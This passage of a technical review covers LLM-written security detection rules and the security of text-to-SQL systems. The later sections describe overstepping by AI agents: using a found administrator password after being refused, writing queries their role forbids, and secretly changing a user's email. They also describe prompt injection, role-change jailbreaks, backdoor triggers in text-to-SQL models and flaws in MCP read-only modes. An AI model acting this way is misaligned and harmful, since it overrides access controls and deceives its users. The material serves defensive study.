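Xu and colleagues' system, ARuleCon, tries to catch such errors by translating both rules into small Python programs and running them on the same artificial logs. This exposes the error only if the logs make the two rules behave differently. Six failures from six addresses would do so, because they trigger only the wrong version, but six failures from one address trigger both. The sample log printed in the paper has just three failures, which would trigger neither.

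The researchers tested ARuleCon on 1,492 conversions among five products. With GPT-5, the converted rules were 9% to 12% more similar to the originals than those the model produced without ARuleCon's extra steps. Depending on the pair of products, 77% to 100% of the conversions passed what the paper calls an execution test, but that test checks only grammar and structure, so the wrong count above could pass it.

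In *RulePilot*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on a smaller scale. Their system converted 30 KQL rules to SPL, and they compared the log entries each converted rule found with those from a known Splunk version of the same rule. The 20 rules that only counted events or listed their attributes gave identical results. The ten that joined several log sources had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 91.3%.

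### Valid rules with the wrong filters

Models now write valid security queries most of the time, if they have enough information about the target system. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) tested queries for IBM QRadar and Google SecOps, whose query languages are less familiar. Nearly all the queries from models such as GPT-4o needed manual changes before they would run. When the researchers supplied lists of permitted keywords and fields, similar past queries and extracts from the manuals, 88% ran unchanged. These were one-off queries to gather evidence about an alert, but a standing rule must follow the same grammar.

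*AutoSigma*, a system that turns written reports about attacks into Sigma rules, did even better on validity. In *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) found that all of its rules were valid and convertible with large cloud-based models, as were about three-quarters with a small local model. Some of this success came from a second model that criticised each draft. Without it, 80% to 93% of the cloud models' rules for each report were valid.

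Validity says little about whether a rule looks for the right thing. Muzammil and colleagues give separate figures for the two-model design described earlier, in which a small model drafts a KQL query and a larger one corrects it. They tested it on 230 requests about Microsoft Defender and on 83 more from a public collection of Sentinel queries:

| Measure | Defender requests | Sentinel collection |
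|---|---|---|
| Syntax accuracy | 0.987 | 0.964 |
| Semantic accuracy | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Overlap with the reference query's filter columns | 0.537 | 0.267 |
| Overlap with the reference query's filter values | 0.562 | 0.100 |

"Semantic accuracy" here means only that the query fits the schema. The last two rows are closer to what a rule depends on, because they compare the columns the query filters and the values it looks for, such as a file name or an address. On the Sentinel collection, more than four in five queries fitted the schema, but the overlap in values was a tenth. That overlap isn't an error rate, because two different filters can select the same records and some requests may not have mentioned the values.

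The Sigma-Hunter study found a similar gap with a different measure. A judge model scored 188 rules from each model out of ten by comparing them with reference rules. Llama 4 averaged 9.1 for syntax but 7.0 for detection logic. Gemma 3 almost always chose the right log source (9.9) but scored 3.8 for its logic. Sigma-Hunter-Mistral had the highest overall score, 8.2, just ahead of gpt-oss:20b with 7.9. However, gpt-oss:20b was also the judge, and none of the rules ran on real logs, so the small lead is weak evidence that Sigma-Hunter-Mistral's rules would detect more attacks.

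### Why similar text is weak evidence

Many studies of generated rules measure how closely the text resembles a reference rule. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

The failed-login rule ends with `where failures > 10`. Changing `>` to `<` alters only one character, so the two rules would score as almost identical on either measure. But the new rule raises an alert for accounts with fewer than ten failures and misses the account under attack. As with SQL, two rules can also look different and still return the same results.

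Saju and Azim raised BLEU from 0.149 for the best unaided model to 0.384 by adding context. The queries became more like the analysts' own, but BLEU doesn't measure how many retrieved the right evidence.

Similarity scores can miss large differences between generated rules. In the AutoSigma study, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues used embeddings to compare generated rules with five reports on a hacking group called APT41. AutoSigma scored 0.764 and an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot scored 0.718. Yet AutoSigma's rules included 95.6% of the addresses, file names and other specific traces listed in the reports, while the chatbot's included only 17.6%.

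Even the 95.6% isn't a detection rate, because attackers can change an address or rename a file in minutes, and a rule that contains every trace of a past attack may miss the next one. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a rule a lower robustness score if it relies on exact addresses or file fingerprints, and a higher one if it checks behaviour, such as how often the company has received email from a sender.

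### Replaying recorded attacks

A better test runs the rule on logs that contain known attacks. Wang and colleagues simulated 61 attacks on a Windows computer, collected 229,968 log entries, and ran generated Splunk rules on them. RulePilot writes a structured plan before the rule and then revises the rule after trying it in Splunk. The table compares it with GPT-4o alone for some of the attackers' aims:

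| Attackers' aim | RulePilot precision | RulePilot recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Running malicious code | 100% | 75% | 91% | 42% |
| Stealing passwords | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| Exploring the system | 67% | 44% | 17% | 10% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 60% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

RulePilot's rules for detecting stolen passwords missed 55% of the malicious log entries and GPT-4o's missed 74%, but an analyst who saw only the alerts would think the rules were perfect, because every alert was real. A missed entry isn't always a missed attack, since one attack can leave many entries. The test also included only about five attacks for each attacker goal, and if RulePilot tried its drafts on the same logs, part of its lead may come from fitting its rules to those logs.

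Recall for privileges was low because the descriptions explained what the attackers were doing but not what it would look like in a log, and neither system could reliably work that out.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more to work with. In each of 50 tasks, an agent could read reports about attacks, explore logs from a simulated attack mixed with ordinary activity, and test queries before submitting a Sigma rule and a KQL query. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. About a third of the available points were for intermediate steps such as finding the right report. For the final rules and queries, Opus earned 0.372 of a possible 0.65, or 57%. Newer models would probably do better.

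The average score across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers and 0.282 for attacks on cloud services. The cloud attacks took several steps and left traces in different logs. A row counted as correct if it matched text patterns the researchers had chosen, so a query that recognised the same attack by another sign could get no credit.

A replay proves little if the test attack comes from the rule itself. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), each simulated attack was a log line built from the rule's own first keyword. As the paper acknowledges, a 100% detection rate on such attacks shows only that the software works. The false-alarm test was more informative because it used ordinary web requests and chat messages written independently of the rules. The chat-message rules raised no false alarms in 700 checks, but by the earlier 3/n estimate, their true false-alarm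 rate could still be about 0.4%, or roughly 4,300 per million messages.

### Running the rule on past logs

Because a rule meets so many harmless events, it also needs a *back-test*, a run on the company's own past logs to count the alerts it would have raised. For the failed-login rule, this query covers the last 30 days:

```
logins
| where login_time > ago(30d)
| where result == "failure"
| summarize failures = count() by username, bin(login_time, 1h)
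| where failures > 10
```

`bin` groups the logins into one-hour periods, so each row of the result represents one alert. Suppose the query returns 412 rows, 360 of them from a backup program that keeps trying an expired password. Correcting the password is safer than excluding the program's account from the rule. Either change would remove the false alarms and leave 52 alerts, or about two a day, but excluding the account would also hide a real attack on it.

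The back-test can't show which attacks the rule would miss unless someone already knows those attacks are in the logs. An intruder who tries one common password on 500 accounts causes one failure on each. The rule counts failures by username, so it never raises an alert, and the 30-day history looks fine. Replaying such an attack would expose the problem, and a second rule that counts failures by internet address could catch the attack.

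*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) combines the two concerns in one metric. It ranks alerts by the detection system's confidence and measures the share of attacks the system finds before it exceeds ten false alarms a day. A team can adjust the limit to match the number of alerts it has time to read.

Bertiger and colleagues test rules for malicious email on messages that experts have already labelled. Each rule's score is the average of two numbers: the share of its flagged messages that are malicious, and the share that are malicious *and* that no other rule found. If a rule flags 40 messages, of which 36 are malicious and nine are new finds, it scores (36/40 + 9/40) / 2, or about 0.56. New finds count extra because they improve the whole collection of rules. The score doesn't directly measure missed attacks, which the researchers say security teams very rarely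 count because they are so hard to track.

### From alerts to automatic action

A company can release a generated rule in stages, so it has evidence from each stage before taking the risks of the next. Davaslioglu and Kompella recommend that an analyst check the rule against the company's own logs and field names, run it on past data, adjust its filters, and deploy it only after a review.

The rule can then run in *alert-only* mode, in which it notifies people but changes nothing. Many rules can stay in this mode. Rules at Sublime Security, where Bertiger and colleagues work, typically flag an email for a person or another model to examine and don't trigger an action by themselves. Because a false alarm then leads only to an extra check, the company can accept a less precise rule to catch more attacks.

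Automatic action requires stronger evidence than alerting. If the failed-login rule locks accounts, every false alarm locks out an employee. Analysts can gather this evidence during the alert-only stage by deciding whether each alert was real. But at two alerts a day, collecting 300 would take five months, and even if all of them were real, up to 1% of future alerts could still be false. If a rule seldom fires, a company might therefore start with a milder action, such as asking the user to confirm the login on a phone.

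The alerts can't show how many attacks the rule missed, however long this stage lasts. The team has to keep testing with simulated attacks.

### One review for thousands of runs

Careful review makes more sense for a standing rule than for most one-off queries. If an analyst spends 30 minutes reviewing a rule that runs every hour for a year, that works out to about a fifth of a second per run. Spending half an hour reviewing a single search could easily take more time than the search was meant to save. Review also prevents more errors in a standing rule, because a mistake missed before release would repeat thousands of times.

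Sublime treats its generated rules like software changes. Its system, ADÉ, tests and revises a rule, and then a reviewer must approve it. Wang and colleagues also consider human checks essential before a RulePilot rule goes into use, although they designed the system to write rules without help.

Models can write rules faster than people can review them, though. RulePilot with GPT-4o takes 78 seconds per rule and costs six cents. AutoSigma writes about 25 rules for each report on APT41, so at half an hour per rule, a reviewer would need more than 12 hours per report. Automatic back-tests can reduce the number of rules to review by rejecting those that raise too many alerts or find nothing that existing rules don't.

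An approval applies to a particular rule running on a particular kind of data. If a model rewrites the rule, someone needs to review it again. The data can also change while the rule stays the same, for instance if the login software starts recording "denied" instead of "failure" after an update. The team could catch this by entering eleven wrong passwords on a test account every week and checking that an alert arrives.

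## How can someone make the system write a harmful query?

An attacker can ask for a harmful query outright, hide instructions in data the model will read, or tamper with the examples the model learns from. All three are variations on SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. Programmers have a reliable defense against the original attack, but it requires a person to decide in advance what the query does, and in text-to-SQL the model determines that.

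### Why the usual cure doesn't carry over

Suppose a company website shows employees their login history. An employee types a username, and the site pastes it into a query:

```
SELECT login_time, ip_address
FROM logins
WHERE username = '[whatever the employee typed]';
```

Putting a username between single quotation marks in a query works for tchen but not for o'brien, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database tries to read `brien` as SQL. An attacker can exploit the same mistake by typing a quotation mark followed by some SQL. In this attack, called *SQL injection*, text that should have been a value becomes part of the command. *TrojanSQL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a login form where the text in the username box turns the password check into a comment. The database ignores comments, so the attacker logs in as the administrator without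 a password.

The standard cure is a *parameterised query*, which sends the structure and the values separately:

```
structure:  SELECT login_time, ip_address FROM logins WHERE username = ?
value:      o'brien
```

The database parses the query before it uses the value, so it can only compare the employee's text with usernames. The method can therefore stop an attack without recognising it.

In text-to-SQL, though, the user's words help determine the query's structure. If someone asks for everything in the users table, the model writes an ordinary SELECT query with no stray quotation marks. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues point out in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* that traditional tools for cleaning up SQL have nothing to flag in such a query. Dave and colleagues list parameterised queries as a countermeasure. These help if the model leaves a placeholder for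 each name or date, but they protect only those values. The model can still choose the payroll table or write DELETE instead of SELECT.

In Wu's design, ordinary code writes the query from a fixed set of question types. This restores the protection because programmers decide every query structure in advance. Pedro and colleagues also advise developers to use parameterised queries or fixed functions instead of letting the model write SQL freely.

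*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to another component that trusts its output, rather than creating the underlying weakness. The paper compares some of these systems to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an employee who can't open the payroll table might get its contents from a chatbot that can.

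### Asking for a harmful query

Pedro and colleagues built a job-listings site with a chatbot whose database account could read and change every table. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, popular software for connecting language models to other programs. LangChain's standard prompt contained no security rules. They tried 20 times each to make the chatbot delete a table, change records and list users' personal details, and every attempt succeeded.

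The researchers then added a rule against changing the database. Simply asking the model to ignore the rule failed, but asking it to ignore the rule and take on a new role worked every time. Another rule limited each user to their own data, and the researchers got around it by claiming to be someone else.

The developer's rules and the user's request both reach the model as text in a prompt. Training can make a model more likely to follow the rules, but nothing forces it to follow them the way a parameterised query forces the database to treat a username as data.

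### Instructions hidden in the data

*Prompt injection* happens when a model follows an instruction contained in text it was given as data. An attacker can easily get such text into a database, even without an account. If they type an instruction into the username box on the login page, the login fails, and the `logins` table records the instruction as a username. When an analyst later asks for failed logins, the instruction enters the model's prompt with the other rows.

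If the system runs only one query per request, the instruction arrives too late to affect that query, but it can still change the answer. Pedro and colleagues put text in a job advertisement that made the chatbot tell other users there were no jobs. The attack worked every time on a version of the chatbot that ran one query, and 60% of the time on an agent.

An agent can do more damage because it can run more queries after reading the planted text. In another attack, the text made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker reset the user's password. The agent then answered the user's original question as if nothing had happened. The attack worked in all 20 attempts. Agents such as APEX-SQL look at sample rows before they write an answer, so planted text could influence them from the start.

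Sometimes every query is harmless and the damage comes from what the assistant does afterwards, so a check on the SQL would find nothing wrong. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes a customer service assistant that can read purchase records and send emails. An attacker leaves an instruction in a feedback form. When an employee asks for a summary of that customer's purchases, the assistant instead sends colleagues an email with a link to a malicious site.

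### Do newer models resist these attacks?

Pedro and colleagues repeated their attacks on seven models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Five were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot, and all five were vulnerable. The email attack only partly worked on two of them, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which changed the address but then revealed the change or got stuck in a loop. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed more elaborate prompts.

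The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts succeeded against all five, but two applications limited what the attacks could do. Dataherald's code blocked any query that changed data, so the analysts could manipulate its answers but not its database. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which prevented the email attack.

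More recent models are still vulnerable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested an open-source agent called DB-GPT with four different models, as well as two commercial services. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded, with 25 attempts at each:

| System | Long conversation that wears down the rules | SQL planted in stored data | False rule planted in a document |
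|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 44% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 12% | 48% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 24% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 24% | 52% |
| Google BigQuery's agent | 24% | 24% | 84% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 0% | 80% |

An attack counted as successful if the planted SQL had any unauthorised effect, even on a single reply, so 44% isn't the share of attacks that damaged a database. The samples are also small, and Sonnet and GPT-5.2 differ by only one successful attack in the middle column. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

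Databricks blocked every attack in the first two columns, often citing a policy it had to follow. But with 25 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 12% by the earlier 3/n estimate. An attacker who studied the refusals might also do better than a fixed set of attacks.

Databricks was much worse at resisting false information. In an example from the same study, an attacker uploads a file with an instruction for the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The resulting query reads only data the user is allowed to see and returns a plausible total that is far too high. A rule against dangerous SQL wouldn't catch this silent error.

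### Poisoned models

An attacker can also build the harmful behaviour into the model as a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. To create one, the attacker trains an existing model on ordinary pairs of questions and queries, plus some pairs in which the question contains the trigger and the query is harmful. The attacker then uploads the model to a public site for companies to download.

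Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with backdoors in six text-to-SQL models. The backdoors worked more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by an average of less than half a percentage point. The researchers also attacked OpenAI's Codex model without retraining it. They put poisoned examples in its prompt and succeeded up to 89% of the time. Systems such as NL2KQL, which choose examples from a collection, could therefore be at risk if an attacker can add to the collection.

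Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, made the triggers harder to notice. One was an extra question mark at the end of the question. A grammar checker flagged about 20% of questions with this trigger and 22% of the same questions without it, so the checker would not help detect the attack. A user could also type the trigger by accident.

In one of their attacks, the trigger made the model turn part of the query into a comment. If that part is the filter that limits a user to their own orders, the query returns everyone's orders. Poisoning 0.44% of the training data, or about 31 of 7,000 examples, made this attack succeed 79.4% of the time on T5-Base, a small model by current standards. At 0.24%, the attack succeeded 61.3% of the time, but at 0.11%, or about eight examples, it never succeeded.

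With 0.44% of the training data poisoned, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61.5% to 56.3%, which a company might notice if it had a clean version to compare. With 4.47% poisoned, the attack succeeded 85.8% of the time and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. An attacker who trains the model can easily poison that much. The smaller percentage matters more if the attacker can only slip a few examples into someone else's training data.

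Two standard SQL checkers, SQLFluff and SQLLint, flagged none of the malicious queries. Both mainly check style and grammar, so a purpose-built security check might still catch them, but a company can't rely on the checkers its programmers already use.

### The SQLBot vulnerabilities

SQLBot is an open-source text-to-SQL system. MITRE's *SQLBot prompt injection allows arbitrary SQL execution and remote code execution*, published in a public register of security flaws in May 2026, rates a flaw in the system 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Anyone with an ordinary SQLBot account could potentially use the flaw to run programs on the database server, which queries don't normally do.

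SQLBot pasted the user's question into the model's prompt without filtering it, so a malicious question could steer the model. It then ran the SQL from the model's reply without checking what it would do. On a PostgreSQL database, that SQL could include a command that starts a program on the server. PostgreSQL reserves this command for administrator accounts and accounts with a special permission, so the attack worked only if the company had connected SQLBot through one of these.

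A filter on the question might have stopped the attack, depending on how the attacker phrased it. Allowing only SELECT queries, or using a database account without the special permission, would have blocked that command whatever the phrasing.

SQLBot had a similar problem earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-32622* (2026), published in March, describes an attack through the company glossary, which explains business terms to the model. Any user could upload a spreadsheet of terms because SQLBot didn't check for permission. It stored the descriptions without cleaning them and later put them in the model's instructions without marking them as data. A malicious description could lead the model to write a command that ran a program on the server.

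The developers fixed the glossary problem in version 1.6.0, closing one way of reaching the model, but SQLBot kept running unchecked SQL until version 1.7.1. When the May notice appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded a working demonstration of the second flaw but no attacks on real users.

### Filters and screening models

A company can try to recognise malicious text before it does harm. Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, trained two small models to do this. One screens the user's request, and the other screens the SQL before it runs. Each check takes about a hundredth of a second.

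In a test with 200 malicious requests, unprotected GPT-3.5 responded with a malicious query to 139 of them and unprotected GPT-4 to 117. With the request filter in place, none of the 200 reached the model that writes the SQL.

However, the 200 requests came from the same collection that the researchers built to train the filter. Of the roughly 5,400 malicious requests in that collection, 3,000 contain an attack pattern from a prepared list, and another 400 are variations on a single template. The result shows that the filter recognises these patterns, but an attacker can use others. Chafik and colleagues acknowledge that new techniques could cause problems.

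The request filter did badly when the harm wasn't visible in the request. The researchers trained a backdoor into a text-to-SQL model and asked it 300 questions containing the trigger. The filter caught only 16, because the rest looked like normal questions. A request filter would also miss instructions in stored data, which aren't part of the request.

The query screen is better placed to catch both because it checks the query the model wrote. It flagged all 300 queries from the poisoned model, but the complete system rejected only 290 of the questions. One possible reason is that the language model coordinating the complete system did not always follow the screen's result. If so, ordinary code should block any query the screen flags.

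Pedro and colleagues use a second model to catch planted instructions. It checks the rows a query returns before the main model reads them, and it can stop the process if it finds instructions there. The best version caught all 60 malicious texts from the security analysts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 texts, it caught 99.55%, missing about five.

This defence runs after the query, so it can't undo a deletion. It can keep planted text from influencing the next query, but the second model has to read the same text and could be manipulated by it too. Its performance was also hard to predict. Giving the second model more context and asking it to explain its reasoning raised GPT-3.5's detection rate from 55% to 100%, but lowered GPT-4's from 98% to 93%.

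Even a very accurate filter offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. Chafik and colleagues' request filter missed about 0.6% of malicious requests in a test on unseen examples. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With *p* = 0.006 and 200 attempts, this comes to 70%. Blocking an account after a few suspicious requests would lower the risk, but a real attacker would learn from each refusal, so the attempts wouldn't be independent.

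Some queries are harmful only because of who is asking. A query that lists every salary in the sales department is routine for the payroll manager but a leak for almost anyone else. A model that screens only the query can't distinguish these cases, but the database can if each person connects with their own permissions.

Other leaks need more than one query. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then the total for every region except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference between the two totals is that person's tax. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 16% of attempts on DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with GPT-5.2. A screen that checks each query separately could approve both, since neither total alone reveals anyone's tax.

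## What damage can a query do, and what can the database itself prevent?

A generated query can change or delete data, reveal data to someone who shouldn't see it, or slow the database down for everyone else. If the query runs under an account with narrow permissions, the database can prevent much of this damage whatever SQL the model writes. Many products instead rely on software that inspects each query before it runs, and researchers found ways around several of these checks in 2025 and 2026.

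### Changed or deleted data

Every connection to a database uses an account, and the database checks each statement against that account's permissions before running it. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create a read-only account for questions about logins like this:

```
CREATE ROLE query_bot LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON logins, staff TO query_bot;
```

If the model now writes `DELETE FROM logins`, the database returns an error, whether the user asked for the deletion, the model misinterpreted the request, or an attacker planted the instruction in a username.

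A SELECT query can change data if it calls a function that does. Suppose an administrator wrote a function called `purge_old_logins`, which deletes old records and returns the number it deleted. `SELECT purge_old_logins();` looks like a request for information. Normally a function has only the permissions of the account that calls it, so this one would fail if the account can't delete those records. But an administrator can make a function run with its owner's permissions, and then the deletion works.

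A *read-only transaction* would stop it. A transaction is a group of statements the database treats as one unit. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on permanent tables, and all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands. An administrator can make read-only the default for an account, but a query can override it, so the account still needs narrow permissions.

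Another option is to run the query on a copy. HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* describes giving each user a separate small database containing only the data they are allowed to see. A query that deleted everything in it would leave the original untouched. But someone has to keep all the copies up to date, and a question about the last hour needs a very recent copy.

Some assistants have to write to the live database, for example to mark an order as shipped. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested what limits the damage in such cases. They ran 22 scripted mistakes on four relational databases. They also gave six small models tasks with hidden hazards on nine data systems, in 9,468 trials. One task asked the agent to tidy up a database by removing everything except five named tables, and a backup copy of the orders was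 not among the five.

The restricted accounts in this study followed the vendors' advice for applications that need to write to the database. They generally prevented agents from removing whole tables but let them delete rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the agents lost almost as many original rows with these accounts as without them. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from agents following a delete instruction hidden in the data.

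An agent with permission to read can also gain permission to write if it finds an administrator's password. The researchers had put one in an ordinary table, and in 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, an agent read the password and used it, usually after the database had refused a command. Larger models may behave differently, but the remedy for any model is to keep passwords out of the tables it can read.

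Backups were the most reliable remedy. In the scripted tests, the minimum backup that each vendor recommends recovered every protected row. But the backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In 215 of the 392 agent trials that ended in permanent loss, the only thing lost was the copy of the orders table, which was stored in the same database as the original.

A company also needs to test its backups by restoring one and checking its contents. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2, a customer of the hosting company Railway, kept restoring backups and getting an empty database. The data had been deleted before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was an accurate copy of an empty database. Railway eventually reconstructed the records from the deleted data.

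### Read-only modes that did not hold

Many AI assistants reach a database through an *MCP server*, a small program that uses the Model Context Protocol standard to give a model access to other software. Several of these servers have a read-only mode that is separate from the permissions of the database account they use.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, describes a server that failed to enforce this mode properly. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-59333*, the server failed because it checked only how a query began.

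Anthropic's example server for PostgreSQL had a better design, but it failed too. It put each request inside a read-only transaction, which PostgreSQL enforced correctly. But the server accepted several statements in one request, and Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a request could end the transaction and then run more statements outside it. Accepting only one statement at a time fixed the problem. An account without write permission would also have prevented the damage, because ending the transaction doesn't change what the account may do. Anthropic retired the server in July 2025, but a month later people were still downloading the vulnerable version about 21,000 times a week.

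Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published three similar notices in September 2026. One, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), describes a PostgreSQL server whose incomplete list of forbidden inputs could let a crafted query change data. Another, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), describes a MySQL server in which comments inside the SQL could hide a statement from the read-only check. AWS calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the real boundary is the MySQL account's permissions.

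According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), the third flaw let a crafted query run programs on the machine that hosts the PostgreSQL database, even in read-only mode. As with SQLBot, this worked only if the company had connected the server through an administrator account or one with a special permission. AWS recommends a dedicated account that can read only the tables it needs, with the list of forbidden inputs as a second layer of protection.

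### Checking the structure of a query

The system in *AgentNLQ* (2026) blocks nine kinds of statement: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. A program that simply searched a query's text for those words would reject some harmless queries and accept some harmful ones. It would reject a query that uses SQL's `REPLACE` function to remove hyphens from phone numbers. It would accept `SELECT purge_old_logins();`, even if that function deletes rows, because the query contains none of the nine words.

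A stronger check first *parses* the query, which means working out its grammatical structure. The result is a tree. Take this query:

```
SELECT username, COUNT(*) FROM logins
WHERE result = 'failure'
GROUP BY username;
```

Its tree looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT
├── output
│   ├── column: username
│   └── function: COUNT
├── from
│   └── table: logins
├── where
│   └── equals
│       ├── column: result
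│       └── text: 'failure'
└── group by
    └── column: username
```

The checker compares every part of the tree with an *allowlist*, a list of what the query may contain. For the login questions, the list might permit a single SELECT statement, the tables `logins` and `staff`, and the functions `COUNT` and `NOW`. The checker refuses any query that contains anything else.

Parsing a query into a tree removes the confusion about words. Comments aren't part of the tree, so they can't disguise a command, and the word "delete" inside quotation marks is only text. An allowlist blocks anything its designers never considered, such as `purge_old_logins`, whereas a list of forbidden words lets it through. A program can also use the tree to edit the query, and HeimdaLLM mentions adding a row limit or removing a forbidden column.

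Checking a query's parse tree fails if the checker skips part of the tree. Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode checks function names, but it didn't check them in the FROM clause, where PostgreSQL also allows functions, so a SELECT could call one that reads files on the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) rates this flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10. A checker can also fail if it parses a query differently from the database that runs it.

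In tests by Kaya and colleagues, a pattern-based list of forbidden words did surprisingly well, matching the restricted accounts on five of nine kinds of mistake, beating them on three and doing worse on one. But the researchers wrote the list alongside the mistakes, which gave it an advantage. Only one of the 22 scripted mistakes was an attempt to get around such a list, whereas an attacker can keep looking for gaps like those in AWS's servers. Such a list is therefore useful against accidents, but a company shouldn't treat it as protection against attacks.

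The server in Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) takes the idea of an allowlist furthest by not accepting SQL from a model. The model chooses from seven operations, such as reading or aggregating records, and ordinary code writes the SQL, much as in Wu's design. Microsoft's reason is that models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries, which are often the ones users want. One of the seven operations deletes records and is on by default, so a company that wants read-only access has to switch it off or restrict permissions.

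### Data shown to the wrong person

A read-only account doesn't protect secrets. If a chatbot uses one account for everybody, that account needs access to everything any user may see, and the database can't tell the users apart. The simplest solution is to run each query with the permissions of the person who asked.

Those permissions can apply to individual columns. Suppose the `staff` table also has a column for salaries:

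```
GRANT SELECT (username, department) ON staff TO analysts;
```

An analyst's query that mentions `salary` anywhere now returns an error, even if it uses the column only in a filter.

Permissions can also apply to rows. These two commands limit people to their own login attempts:

```
ALTER TABLE logins ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_logins ON logins
  USING (username = current_user);
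```

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database normally tests this condition on each row before it applies the query's own conditions. If tchen asks for every login in the company, the result contains only tchen's. The rule depends on `current_user`, the name of the database account, so it won't work as intended if everyone connects as `query_bot`. Administrators bypass such rules, and the account that owns the table normally does too, so a chatbot that connects through one of those accounts has no row protection.

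Row rules can also cause silent errors. If tchen asks "How many logins failed yesterday?", the database counts only tchen's failures and returns a number with no sign that it left anyone out. PostgreSQL has a setting that returns an error whenever a rule would filter the results. Its documentation suggests the setting for backups, but a text-to-SQL system could also use it to detect answers that may be partial and tell the user.

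Telling the model about the permissions is no substitute for enforcing them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, defined a permission as a combination of table, column and operation, such as reading `salary` in `staff`. A role may run a query only if it has every permission that the query needs:

```
permissions the query needs ⊆ permissions of the role
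```

Researchers invented job roles for 53 databases and paired them with questions from existing benchmarks, which produced 21,502 test cases. Many systems that had scored well without access restrictions did much worse with them, often because they wrote queries that broke the rules in their prompts. Some models correctly worked out that a role couldn't see the data and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) contrasts the free-form output of a language model with a database's permission checks, which follow fixed rules and give the same result every time.

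It still helps to give the model the access rules, because an error from the database doesn't help the user much. In an example from Fei and Yang, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee but isn't allowed to see which department each employee belongs to. The database correctly blocks the query. A system given the rules could have explained the problem beforehand or suggested a question the analyst is allowed to ask.

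A restricted view offers a middle way between full access and none:

```
CREATE VIEW salary_by_department AS
  SELECT department, AVG(salary) AS average_salary
  FROM staff
  GROUP BY department;
GRANT SELECT ON salary_by_department TO analysts;
```

The view reads the `staff` table with the view owner's permissions, so analysts can see the averages without access to anyone's salary. This also protects against exploratory queries, because an agent working for an analyst can't look at ten salaries to find out how the database stores them.

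Views that hide rows need more care. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* warns that the database may run a function from the user's query before it removes the hidden rows. If the function's error message includes the value it was processing, the message can reveal data from a hidden row. The `security_barrier` setting prevents this, but it is off by default because it can make queries much slower. Even with the setting on, a query's running time may reveal something about the hidden rows.

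### Secrets in permitted answers

Users can sometimes work out restricted data from data they are allowed to see. Fei and Yang mention a role that can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. Someone who earns $40 an hour and worked 1,800 hours made $72,000. The `salary_by_department` view has a similar weakness, since the average salary in a department with one employee is that person's salary.

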